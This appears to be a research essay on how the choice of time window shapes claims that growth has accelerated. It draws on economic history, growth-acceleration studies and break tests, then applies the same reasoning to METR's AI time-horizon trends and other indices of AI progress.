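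Another difficulty for the continuous view is that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. If growth comes from having many people, China was a likelier place for it to start, with about 30 times Britain's population. Christiano regarded this as noise. He roughly estimated that Roodman's model, started from AD 1000, would date the Industrial Revolution only to within 500 to 1,000 years, so China might have followed a few centuries later. Garfinkel answered that most economic historians see no sign that China was about to industrialise. Its population boom in the eighteenth century came mainly from new crops and more farmland. Britain's lead is still weak evidence against the model, because a model with an error of 500 years can't predict which country will industrialise first, but this also means it poorly explains the event that historians most want to understand.

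Neither view makes another acceleration unlikely. Garfinkel thinks that someone who counts two past jumps in growth should consider a third jump more likely than not. Roodman accepts that growth may speed up in episodes, but notes that if the pattern Hanson describes continued, it would also lead to something like a singularity.

### Whether small S-curves add up to a smooth trend

One participant in the discussion thought growth looks jumpy at every scale. In this view, an industry improves quickly, levels off and often declines, and the whole economy may follow the same pattern with a few very large S-curves. Christiano disagreed about the industries, saying that computer chips, batteries, farming and manufacturing have become steadily more productive for decades or longer. Adoption of a technology does follow an S-curve, because it can't exceed 100%, but productivity has no such ceiling.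 The other participant thought some of the published productivity curves did flatten out. Neither ran a statistical test.

The economic historian Anton Howes described the whole economy much as Kurzweil describes computing, as a series of S-curves that can add up to steady growth. The first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain a lot, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm that wants a tractor has one. The gains from lowering tariffs or conquering land are also limited. When new improvements come too far apart, the economy stagnates.

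Whether the total looks smooth also depends on how much the improvements differ in size. Suppose growth over a long period comes from 100 S-curves. They might all be the same size, or the second largest might be half the size of the largest, the third a third, and so on. The sizes could also fall faster, with the second a quarter of the largest and the third a ninth.

| Sizes of the 100 improvements | Share of growth from the largest | Share from the three largest |
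|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1% | 3% |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... | 19% | 35% |
| 1, 1/4, 1/9, ... | 61% | 83% |

The last row would look like three revolutions, and the first like a steady climb if the improvements arrived evenly, even though both have the same number of S-curves. Finding S-curves in individual industries therefore doesn't show whether the whole economy grew smoothly or abruptly, and a smooth total doesn't rule out S-curves within industries. Researchers would need to measure how much each improvement added to output, which is difficult because an improvement in one industry can affect others. Cheaper steel, for example, makes machines cheaper in industries that have invented nothing.

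An improvement in one industry also has little effect on total output while that industry is small. Howes notes that an astonishing advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming.

### The Industrial Revolution up close

Estimates of how fast Britain grew also depend on how much weight each industry is given. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output grew by about 2% a year in the last two decades of the eighteenth century and by about 3% in the first three decades of the nineteenth. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later reduced these rates to roughly 1.4% and 1.9%, partly by giving less weight to cotton and other fast-growing industries. An industry that grows by 7% a year adds about one percentage point to total growth if it makes up 15% of the economy, but only about a third of a point if it makes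 up 5%.

Over the whole 50 years, output grows by a factor of 3.7 at the older rates and 2.3 at the newer ones. If both lead to the same output around 1830, the newer rates imply a slower revolution that started from a higher level, with the economy of 1780 more than 50% larger than Deane and Cole's rates suggest. Broadberry's estimates for the first half of the nineteenth century put total output growth at about 2.1% a year, much closer to Crafts and Harley's figure than to Deane and Cole's.

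Productivity measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of land, labour and capital. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates it for England from 1250 to 1870. The estimates have to allow for plagues, because a smaller population left more land for each worker and raised wages even without new inventions. The paper finds no productivity growth before 1600 and slow growth after that.

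Bouscasse and colleagues have changed their dates and growth rates between versions. *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the abstract of an early draft, which put growth at 4% a decade until 1810. In their 2023 draft, they lowered that rate and moved the second acceleration to about 1770. In their latest figures, they lower the rate again and move the acceleration back to about 1810.

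| Version | Slower phase | Faster phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 draft | 4% a decade, 1600–1810 | After 1810 |
| 2023 draft | 3% a decade, 1600–1760 | 6% a decade from 1770 |
| Latest | 2% a decade, 1600–1800 | 5% a decade, 1810–1860 |

The starting date is 1600 in all three, but the growth rate for the next two centuries has halved. Productivity takes 350 years to double at 2% a decade and about 140 years at 5%. The difference is about 0.3 percentage points a year, too little for anyone living through it to notice.

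Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the shrinking importance of land. When production depends heavily on land, each extra worker soon adds less output than the last. Suppose labour and capital both grow by 1.3% a year and land is fixed. If land accounts for half of production, output grows by 0.65% a year without any gain in productivity. If land's share falls to a fifth, output grows by about 1%. Output growth can therefore rise considerably as an economy moves from farming to manufacturing, even if productivity growth hardly changes.

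Whether "revolution" fits depends on the time scale. The word is misleading for the British economy over years or decades, because the growth rate rose gradually. It fits much better at a resolution of about a century. At that scale, total output clearly broke with the preceding centuries, and world output from 1820 to 1913 was higher than Roodman's model can easily explain. Over several thousand years, the growth of the last few centuries still stands out, but the figures are too poor to show whether growth had already been speeding up for millennia. For farming worldwide, the word makes sense only at a resolution of thousands of years, though individual regions may have changed much faster.

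Historians still disagree about the causes. Allen emphasises high wages and cheap coal, while the economic historian Joel Mokyr emphasises the growth of useful knowledge. Others point to Europe's division into many competing states, which tried different policies and copied the ones that worked. Some credit the Glorious Revolution of 1688 and the political reforms that followed. If productivity growth began in 1600, those reforms came almost a century too late to start it, but they could have helped it continue.

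## How the fitting window decides whether growth has sped up

Most countries have had yearly national accounts since the 1950s or 1960s, so economists don't have to guess at growth since then as historians do at output in AD 1. Yet economists' counts of growth takeoffs in these accounts range from nine to more than a hundred. They use similar data but look for different growth rates over different lengths of time.

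### Counting accelerations in national economies

Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, use eight-year windows. For each year, they fit one growth rate of GDP per head to the eight years that start then and another to the eight years that end then. A year can mark the start of an acceleration if it meets three conditions:

- Growth afterwards is at least 3.5% a year.
- This is at least 2 percentage points faster than before.
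- Income ends the window no lower than its previous peak, which rules out simple recoveries.

"Growth Accelerations" finds 83 accelerations in 110 countries between 1957 and 1992, so a typical country had about a one-in-four chance of starting one in any decade.

Aizenman and Spiegel (2007), in *Takeoffs*, look instead for countries that escape stagnation. They also describe a stricter count by the economist William Easterly, who required growth to rise from about zero and stay up permanently. The three definitions compare as follows:

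| What they count | Growth before | Growth after | Required duration | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent takeoffs (Easterly) | −0.5% to 0.5% | Above 1.5% | Permanent | 9 in 127 countries |
| Growth accelerations | At least 2 points slower | At least 3.5% | 8 years | 83 in 110 countries |
| Takeoffs from stagnation | Below 1% for 5 years | Above 3% | 5 years, within 10 years of the stagnation | 131, after 54% of 241 stagnation episodes |

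Easterly concluded that takeoffs are rare, while Hausmann and colleagues call accelerations quite frequent. Both can be right, because a country can satisfy any one of the three definitions and fail the other two:

| Growth path | Permanent takeoff | Growth acceleration | Takeoff from stagnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, then 4% for five years, then 0% | No | No | Yes |
| 0%, then 2% from then on | Yes | No | No |
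| 4.2%, then 8% | No | Yes | No |

The last row shows China around 1990. The country in the first row fails the eight-year test because a line fitted to any eight years of its record rises by at most 3.3% a year. It would pass with five-year windows.

Hausmann and colleagues call their settings "defensible, but admittedly arbitrary", and report what happens when they change them:

| Rule | Accelerations found |
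|---|---|
| Original settings | 83 |
| Five-year windows | 125 |
| Ten-year windows | 37 |
| Minimum growth of 3% instead of 3.5% | 90 |
| Minimum growth of 4% | 68 |
| Minimum rise of 1.5 points instead of 2 | 93 |
| Minimum rise of 2.5 points | 67 |

Changing the window affects the number of accelerations found far more than changing the thresholds does. Shorter windows yield more accelerations partly because they use less data at either end of the record, leaving more starting years to test. There are about 42 possible starting years with five-year windows, 36 with eight-year windows and 32 with ten-year windows. But the number of accelerations per possible starting year also falls as the window lengthens, from 3.0 to 2.3 to 1.2.

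Some of the extra accelerations in short windows are real bursts of growth that soon ended, and others may be chance. Suppose an economy's trend never changes, but independent shocks move its growth by about 3 percentage points a year. Average growth would still rise by at least 2 points from one window to the next 17% of the time with five-year windows, 11% with eight-year windows and 8% with ten-year windows.

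Looking further ahead also reduces the count. Hausmann and colleagues could follow 69 of their accelerations for roughly another decade. Growth stayed above 2% a year in 37 of them, slowed to between 0% and 2% in 16, and turned negative in the other 16. Aizenman and Spiegel call 46% of their takeoffs sustained, meaning that the takeoffs lasted at least eight years. But they consider a takeoff over only when average growth since its start falls below 3%. If a country grew by 6% a year for five years and then stopped growing, its average would still be 3% after ten years, so its takeoff would count as sustained despite five years of stagnation.

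The eight-year test can also miss a large acceleration if it is gradual. SUERF, a European network for research on money and finance, points out that the test finds no acceleration in India since the early 1990s, despite the country's strong growth, because growth never rose by 2 points between one window and the next. If a country's growth rate rises by 0.2 points every year, the fitted rates before and after any date differ by only 1.4 points, so growth could climb from 2% to 8% over thirty years without passing the test. Pritchett, Sen and colleagues argue that growth is "episodic", with countries shifting between periods of slow and fast growth, but a test designed to find sudden rises cannot show how common gradual accelerations are.

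Some accelerations depend on the data source. When Hausmann and colleagues repeated their analysis with World Bank data, they could check 56 of their episodes and found 46 again, though sometimes with a different starting year. The most extreme failure to replicate was Haiti in 1990, where growth rose by 15 points in the original data but fell by 3.6 points in the World Bank's.

### How uncertain a short trend is

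A growth rate fitted to a short window is uncertain even when the underlying trend is perfectly steady. Suppose the logarithm of a quantity follows a straight line, and each observation misses the line by an independent random error with standard deviation σ. If n observations are spread evenly over W years, the standard error of the fitted growth rate is about

σ√12/(W√n)

The formula contains W because the same error in the data tilts a short line more than a long one. It contains √n because errors partly cancel when there are more observations. Halving the window doubles the slope error through W and, by halving the number of observations, multiplies it by another √2, making it 2.8 times as large. A window a quarter as long has eight times the slope error.

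The table shows a quantity whose true doubling time is six months. It assumes four observations a year and a σ of 0.4, so an observation is typically about 50% too high or 33% too low.

| Window | Observations | Error in the log growth rate, per year | Typical range of the estimated doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 32 | 0.03 | 5.9–6.1 months |
| 4 years | 16 | 0.09 | 5.6–6.4 months |
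| 2 years | 8 | 0.24 | 5.1–7.3 months |
| 1 year | 4 | 0.69 | 4–12 months |

The typical range is one standard error either way, so about a third of estimates would fall outside it. Anyone who searched the eight-year record for its fastest single year would usually find a doubling time of about 3.5 months and could easily mistake that year for an acceleration.

Shocks to a national economy's output often carry over into later years. When they do, the error in average growth falls only with the square root of the window's length, as it did for the economy with random yearly shocks. Halving the window then multiplies the error by 1.4, rather than by 2.8 as it does when measurement errors are unrelated to one another.

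### Tests for a trend break

The economist Gregory Chow devised the standard test for a break at a date chosen in advance. An analyst fits one line to the whole record and then separate lines before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the question is whether they fit better by more than chance would explain. The test statistic is

F = [(S − S1 − S2)/2] / [(S1 + S2)/(n − 4)]

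S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S1 and S2 are the sums around the two separate lines. The 2 is the number of extra parameters, a second starting level and a second slope, and the 4 is the total number of parameters in the two lines. Suppose that, with 24 observations, the squared errors add up to 10 for the single line and 7 for the two lines together. F is then 1.5/0.35, or 4.3. This is above the usual 5% threshold of about 3.5, so the analyst would report a break.

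That threshold is too low if the analyst chose the date by looking at the graph for where the line seems to bend. In a record without a break, each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. Across 20 independent tests, each at a different date, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates share much of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

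The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out how to allow for the search. His method runs the Chow test at every date except those near the ends of the record, then compares the largest result with the largest that chance would produce. If the analyst leaves out 15% of the dates at each end, the threshold for F rises to roughly 6, so the 4.3 in the example is no longer good evidence of a break. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. Their method finds the best dates for one break, two breaks and so on, and tests whether each additional break improves the fit enough to justify including it. Hausmann and colleagues mention that such tests can have problems in small samples.

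"Growth Accelerations" (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik) uses an F-statistic only to choose the starting year of an episode that has already met the paper's conditions on growth. It doesn't select episodes by statistical significance because such a test would treat volatile and stable economies differently. If growth rises from 1% to 4% in two countries, the change may be significant in the one with steady growth but not in the one with large swings, although both accelerated equally. A tiny acceleration can also be significant in a very stable economy. Nearly all of the paper's 83 episodes are statistically significant too, but the test needs a higher threshold when the date was chosen for its good fit than when it was fixed in advance.

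A significant break does not show that growth changed suddenly, because Chow's test compares one line with two, and two lines also fit a smooth bend better than one does. If the growth rate rises steadily over the whole record, splitting the record in the middle removes 94% of the squared error that a single line leaves, even though there is no break. An analyst who wants to claim a sudden change should also fit a smoothly accelerating curve, such as a line with an added t² term. If the curve predicts held-out observations as well as the two lines do, the analyst can conclude that growth sped up but not that it did so abruptly.

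### METR's time horizons

The best-known claim of acceleration in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each model by the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

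probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a person would need. In a post for METR (2026), one of the method's main developers tried to correct the misreading that it is how long a model can work alone. AI models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

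In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates and gave the doubling time of the leading models' horizons for three starting dates:

| Start of the window | Doubling time | Interval | Growth per year | A 5-hour horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6-fold | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 7-fold | 35 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | None given | 17-fold | 86 hours |

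Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the best model METR had measured at that point, had a horizon of roughly five hours. From there, a forecaster could expect a horizon of either two or eleven working days a year later, depending only on the start date of the trend line.

The intervals for the trends since 2019 and since 2023 come from different sets of tasks, so the small gap between them is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. METR had expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 but did not retest the models from before 2023. The trend since 2019 therefore combines old and new results, and its interval comes from the old tasks alone. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, with an interval of 129–211 days that overlaps heavily with the interval for the trend since 2019. The new tasks made the trend since 2023 steeper because they lowered the estimates for two versions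 of GPT-4, near its start, by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5, near its end, by 55%. METR thinks the new suite is better overall, but that it probably measures a slightly different mix of difficulties.

An interval matters most for the 89-day estimate because its window is the shortest. The window since 2023 covers 2.7 years, from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, while the window since 2024 covers at most 1.9 years. If the error grows as the slope formula predicts, the 89-day estimate would have an interval of about 72–116 days, which overlaps with the interval for the estimate since 2023. This is only a rough guide, since every model is scored on the same tasks and so the errors are not independent.

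The 2024 start date also falls near the end of a slow stretch. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-4o followed fourteen months later with a horizon of only about 5 minutes on the new tasks. A line that starts in 2024 leaves out most of that slow period but includes the catch-up after it.

The unit of measurement may make the catch-up look faster than it was. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task equally harder for AI. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through most of this easy range in 2024, so some of the rapid growth since then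 probably reflects the tasks rather than faster technical progress.

Starting in 2025 avoids the easy range, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of about an hour that February. But a window this short depends heavily on the last model in it:

| Last model | Its horizon | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 113 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 97 days |
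| Claude Opus 4.6, private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 122 days |

These doubling times are rough because they use only the first and last models. The last two rows describe the same model. METR has published some of its tasks and solutions, and a March 2026 analysis for METR (2026) found that leaving those out cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Anthropic said it had not trained on the published tasks, and the analysis found that a handful of machine learning tasks caused almost the whole difference. So whether growth seems to have sped up or slowed down after November 2025 can depend on a few tasks.

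The overall uncertainty about Opus 4.6 is even larger. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for its time horizon. With the same starting point, that range alone would allow a doubling time of 57 to 144 days. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, slightly more than the trend since 2019 implied. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours. She did not take that figure literally, but decided that her forecasts had been much too conservative. Forecasters who rely on a long window will be slow to notice a real acceleration, but a short window will often lead them to see accelerations that never happened.

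In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in August 2025 that the doubling time was 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer record. Five months later, a fit to METR's old tasks gave 109 days for the whole period since 2024, which is shorter than either of Greenblatt's figures for those years. Newer models account for some of the change, but a line fitted to two years can also be steeper than the lines fitted to each year separately. For example, if a horizon doubles twice within each year and once more in a jump at New Year, it doubles five times in two years. That is an average of 2.5 doublings a year, compared with two when each year is fitted alone.

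### Corrections and the ceiling of the task suite

The March 2026 analysis also explains an error that METR had just corrected. The old calculation penalised steep success curves, which made all the curves slightly too flat and raised the horizons of strong models. Fixing the error lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

A correction at one end of a trend matters more in a short window. Suppose the last model's horizon is corrected down by 20% and the first model's stays the same. The doubling time measured from 2019 would rise from 196 to about 201 days (under 3%), and the doubling time measured from 2024 would rise from 89 to about 93 days (just over 4%). Both changes are small compared with the effect of moving the starting date.

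The choice of curve can affect individual models' horizons in surprising ways. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve decline more gently, which raised its predicted success rate on very long tasks. Reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

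METR also has to estimate how long its tasks take people. It had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. According to the March analysis, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time.

Errors like these affect the horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with different treatments of the human times, including one that counted people's failed attempts. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all horizons by the same number shifts the whole line on a log scale without changing its slope.

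An error in the human completion times that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks. If these people finished five-hour tasks in half the normal time, while the times for five-minute tasks were right, the measured 60-fold growth from five minutes to five hours would really be 120-fold, and the true doubling time would be about 14% shorter than measured. The choice among METR's three starting dates has a larger effect, changing the doubling time by more than half.

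By the spring of 2026, the best models were nearing the limit of the task suite, in which no task took people more than 30 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. This limit can hide either a speedup or a slowdown in growth. If a model can do nearly every task, its horizon might be 20 hours or 200. Recording it as 16 would make growth appear to slow, while leaving the model out would end the trend before the newest models.

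Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's newest evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) and warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

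Newsroom America also writes that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. METR's first published figure was seven months, and four months is close to its later estimate for the period since 2023. Both numbers are real results, but a reader who sees them without their starting dates could conclude that growth nearly doubled in speed between the two plots.

METR found in its original paper that an exponential curve fits much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. The comparison covered models released between early 2019 and March 2025, so it included little of the period in which growth may have sped up. It is good evidence that a constant growth rate described the first six years well, but it cannot rule out a later acceleration.

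### A higher level or a rate that keeps rising

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many AI benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. It estimates that the best scores began rising about 90% faster in April 2024 and have risen at a roughly steady rate since. Comparing 2025 with 2023 therefore shows a large acceleration, but comparing 2026 with 2025 shows almost none.

Anthropic's index gives a different result for the most recent year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how fast Anthropic's own models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The slow baseline in this comparison is almost exactly the period that Epoch's index shows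 as fast.

METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If the normal rate was 25% higher than the baseline rate, the acceleration would shrink from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.5. METR also noted that the index measures easily verified tasks and might exaggerate real improvement. Outsiders cannot fully check the result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

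The two indices may differ partly because they include different models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thezvi accepts that someone looking only at publicly released models could see one step up with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Adding unreleased Anthropic models raises the estimate from about 1.7 times the old rate to 1.9 times, and makes a single step less plausible.

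A step up, a faster steady rate and a rate that keeps rising can look identical at first. Suppose an index had been gaining 10 points a year and then gains 20:

| What happened | Gain in the first year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump of 10 points | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A lasting change of rate | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A rate that keeps rising | 20 | 30 | 40 |

In all three cases, a window that covers only the first year shows growth twice as fast as before, but by the end of the third year the index has gained 40, 60 or 90 points, depending on the case. The Anthropic comparison covers about one year of faster growth, so it is stronger evidence that something changed than that the rate will keep rising. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi describes forecasters who moved their dates for superintelligence forward after METR's report, and asks whether they were really that sensitive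 to a few points on a graph. The essay still treats superintelligence in 2027 as a realistic possibility.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He distinguishes a higher level from a rate that is still rising. His main evidence comes from inside AI companies. He finds that the length of OpenAI's own research tasks that its models could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

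OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows faster growth, using a window that starts in March. By October, estimated success had risen from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. These figures are compatible with Naam's if the models improved most on tasks they had usually failed. Fitting METR's curve to the two groups of tasks gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of well over a year. This calculation extends the curve far below the two-hour tasks, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but it shows that the required success rate can change the result as much as the window does.

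Naam's four months are also too short to establish a long-run rate. If AI companies release a new model every few months, a four-month window may contain one release or two, which alone could double the apparent growth.

Changing the window can even reverse which of two trends looks faster. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu finds that one price series falls faster over a seven-month window and the other over a thirteen-month window. Suppose one company halved its price ten months ago and has not changed it since, while another cuts its price by 3% every month. Over the last seven months, the first price has not fallen and the second has fallen by 19%. Over thirteen months, the first has fallen by 50% and the second by 33%.

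### What a claim of acceleration should state

An analyst who claims that growth has sped up should give the dates of both windows, because a ratio such as "twice as fast" depends as much on the earlier period as on the later one. The analyst should also explain why the later window starts where it does. A good reason does not depend on how the graph looks. METR's starting date of 2023, for example, comes from the models it retested on its new tasks. If the analyst chose the date because growth seemed to pick up then, any significance test has to account for the search for a starting date.

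A claim that growth has sped up also needs a confidence interval, preferably for the difference between the two growth rates. Checking whether the rates' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute, especially when one fitting window contains the other and both use the same models. If the test changed during the period, as METR's tasks did, the analyst should also report the trend on the old version.

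Finally, the analyst should repeat the calculation with other windows. Hausmann and colleagues did something similar when they looked for the causes of accelerations, by varying their thresholds and data sources. Which accelerations they found, and how many, depended heavily on these choices, but a political shift towards autocracy went with a higher chance of acceleration every time, by 5 to 12 percentage points.

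In METR's January 2026 results, the 50% time horizon on its software tasks doubled every 131 days from 2023 to late 2025, with an interval of 107–161 days. The window starts with the oldest models tested on the new tasks. The doubling time is 165 days on the old tasks, 196 days if the window starts in 2019, and 89 days if it starts in 2024. All of these figures predate the March correction, which lowered the newest models' horizons by up to 20%.
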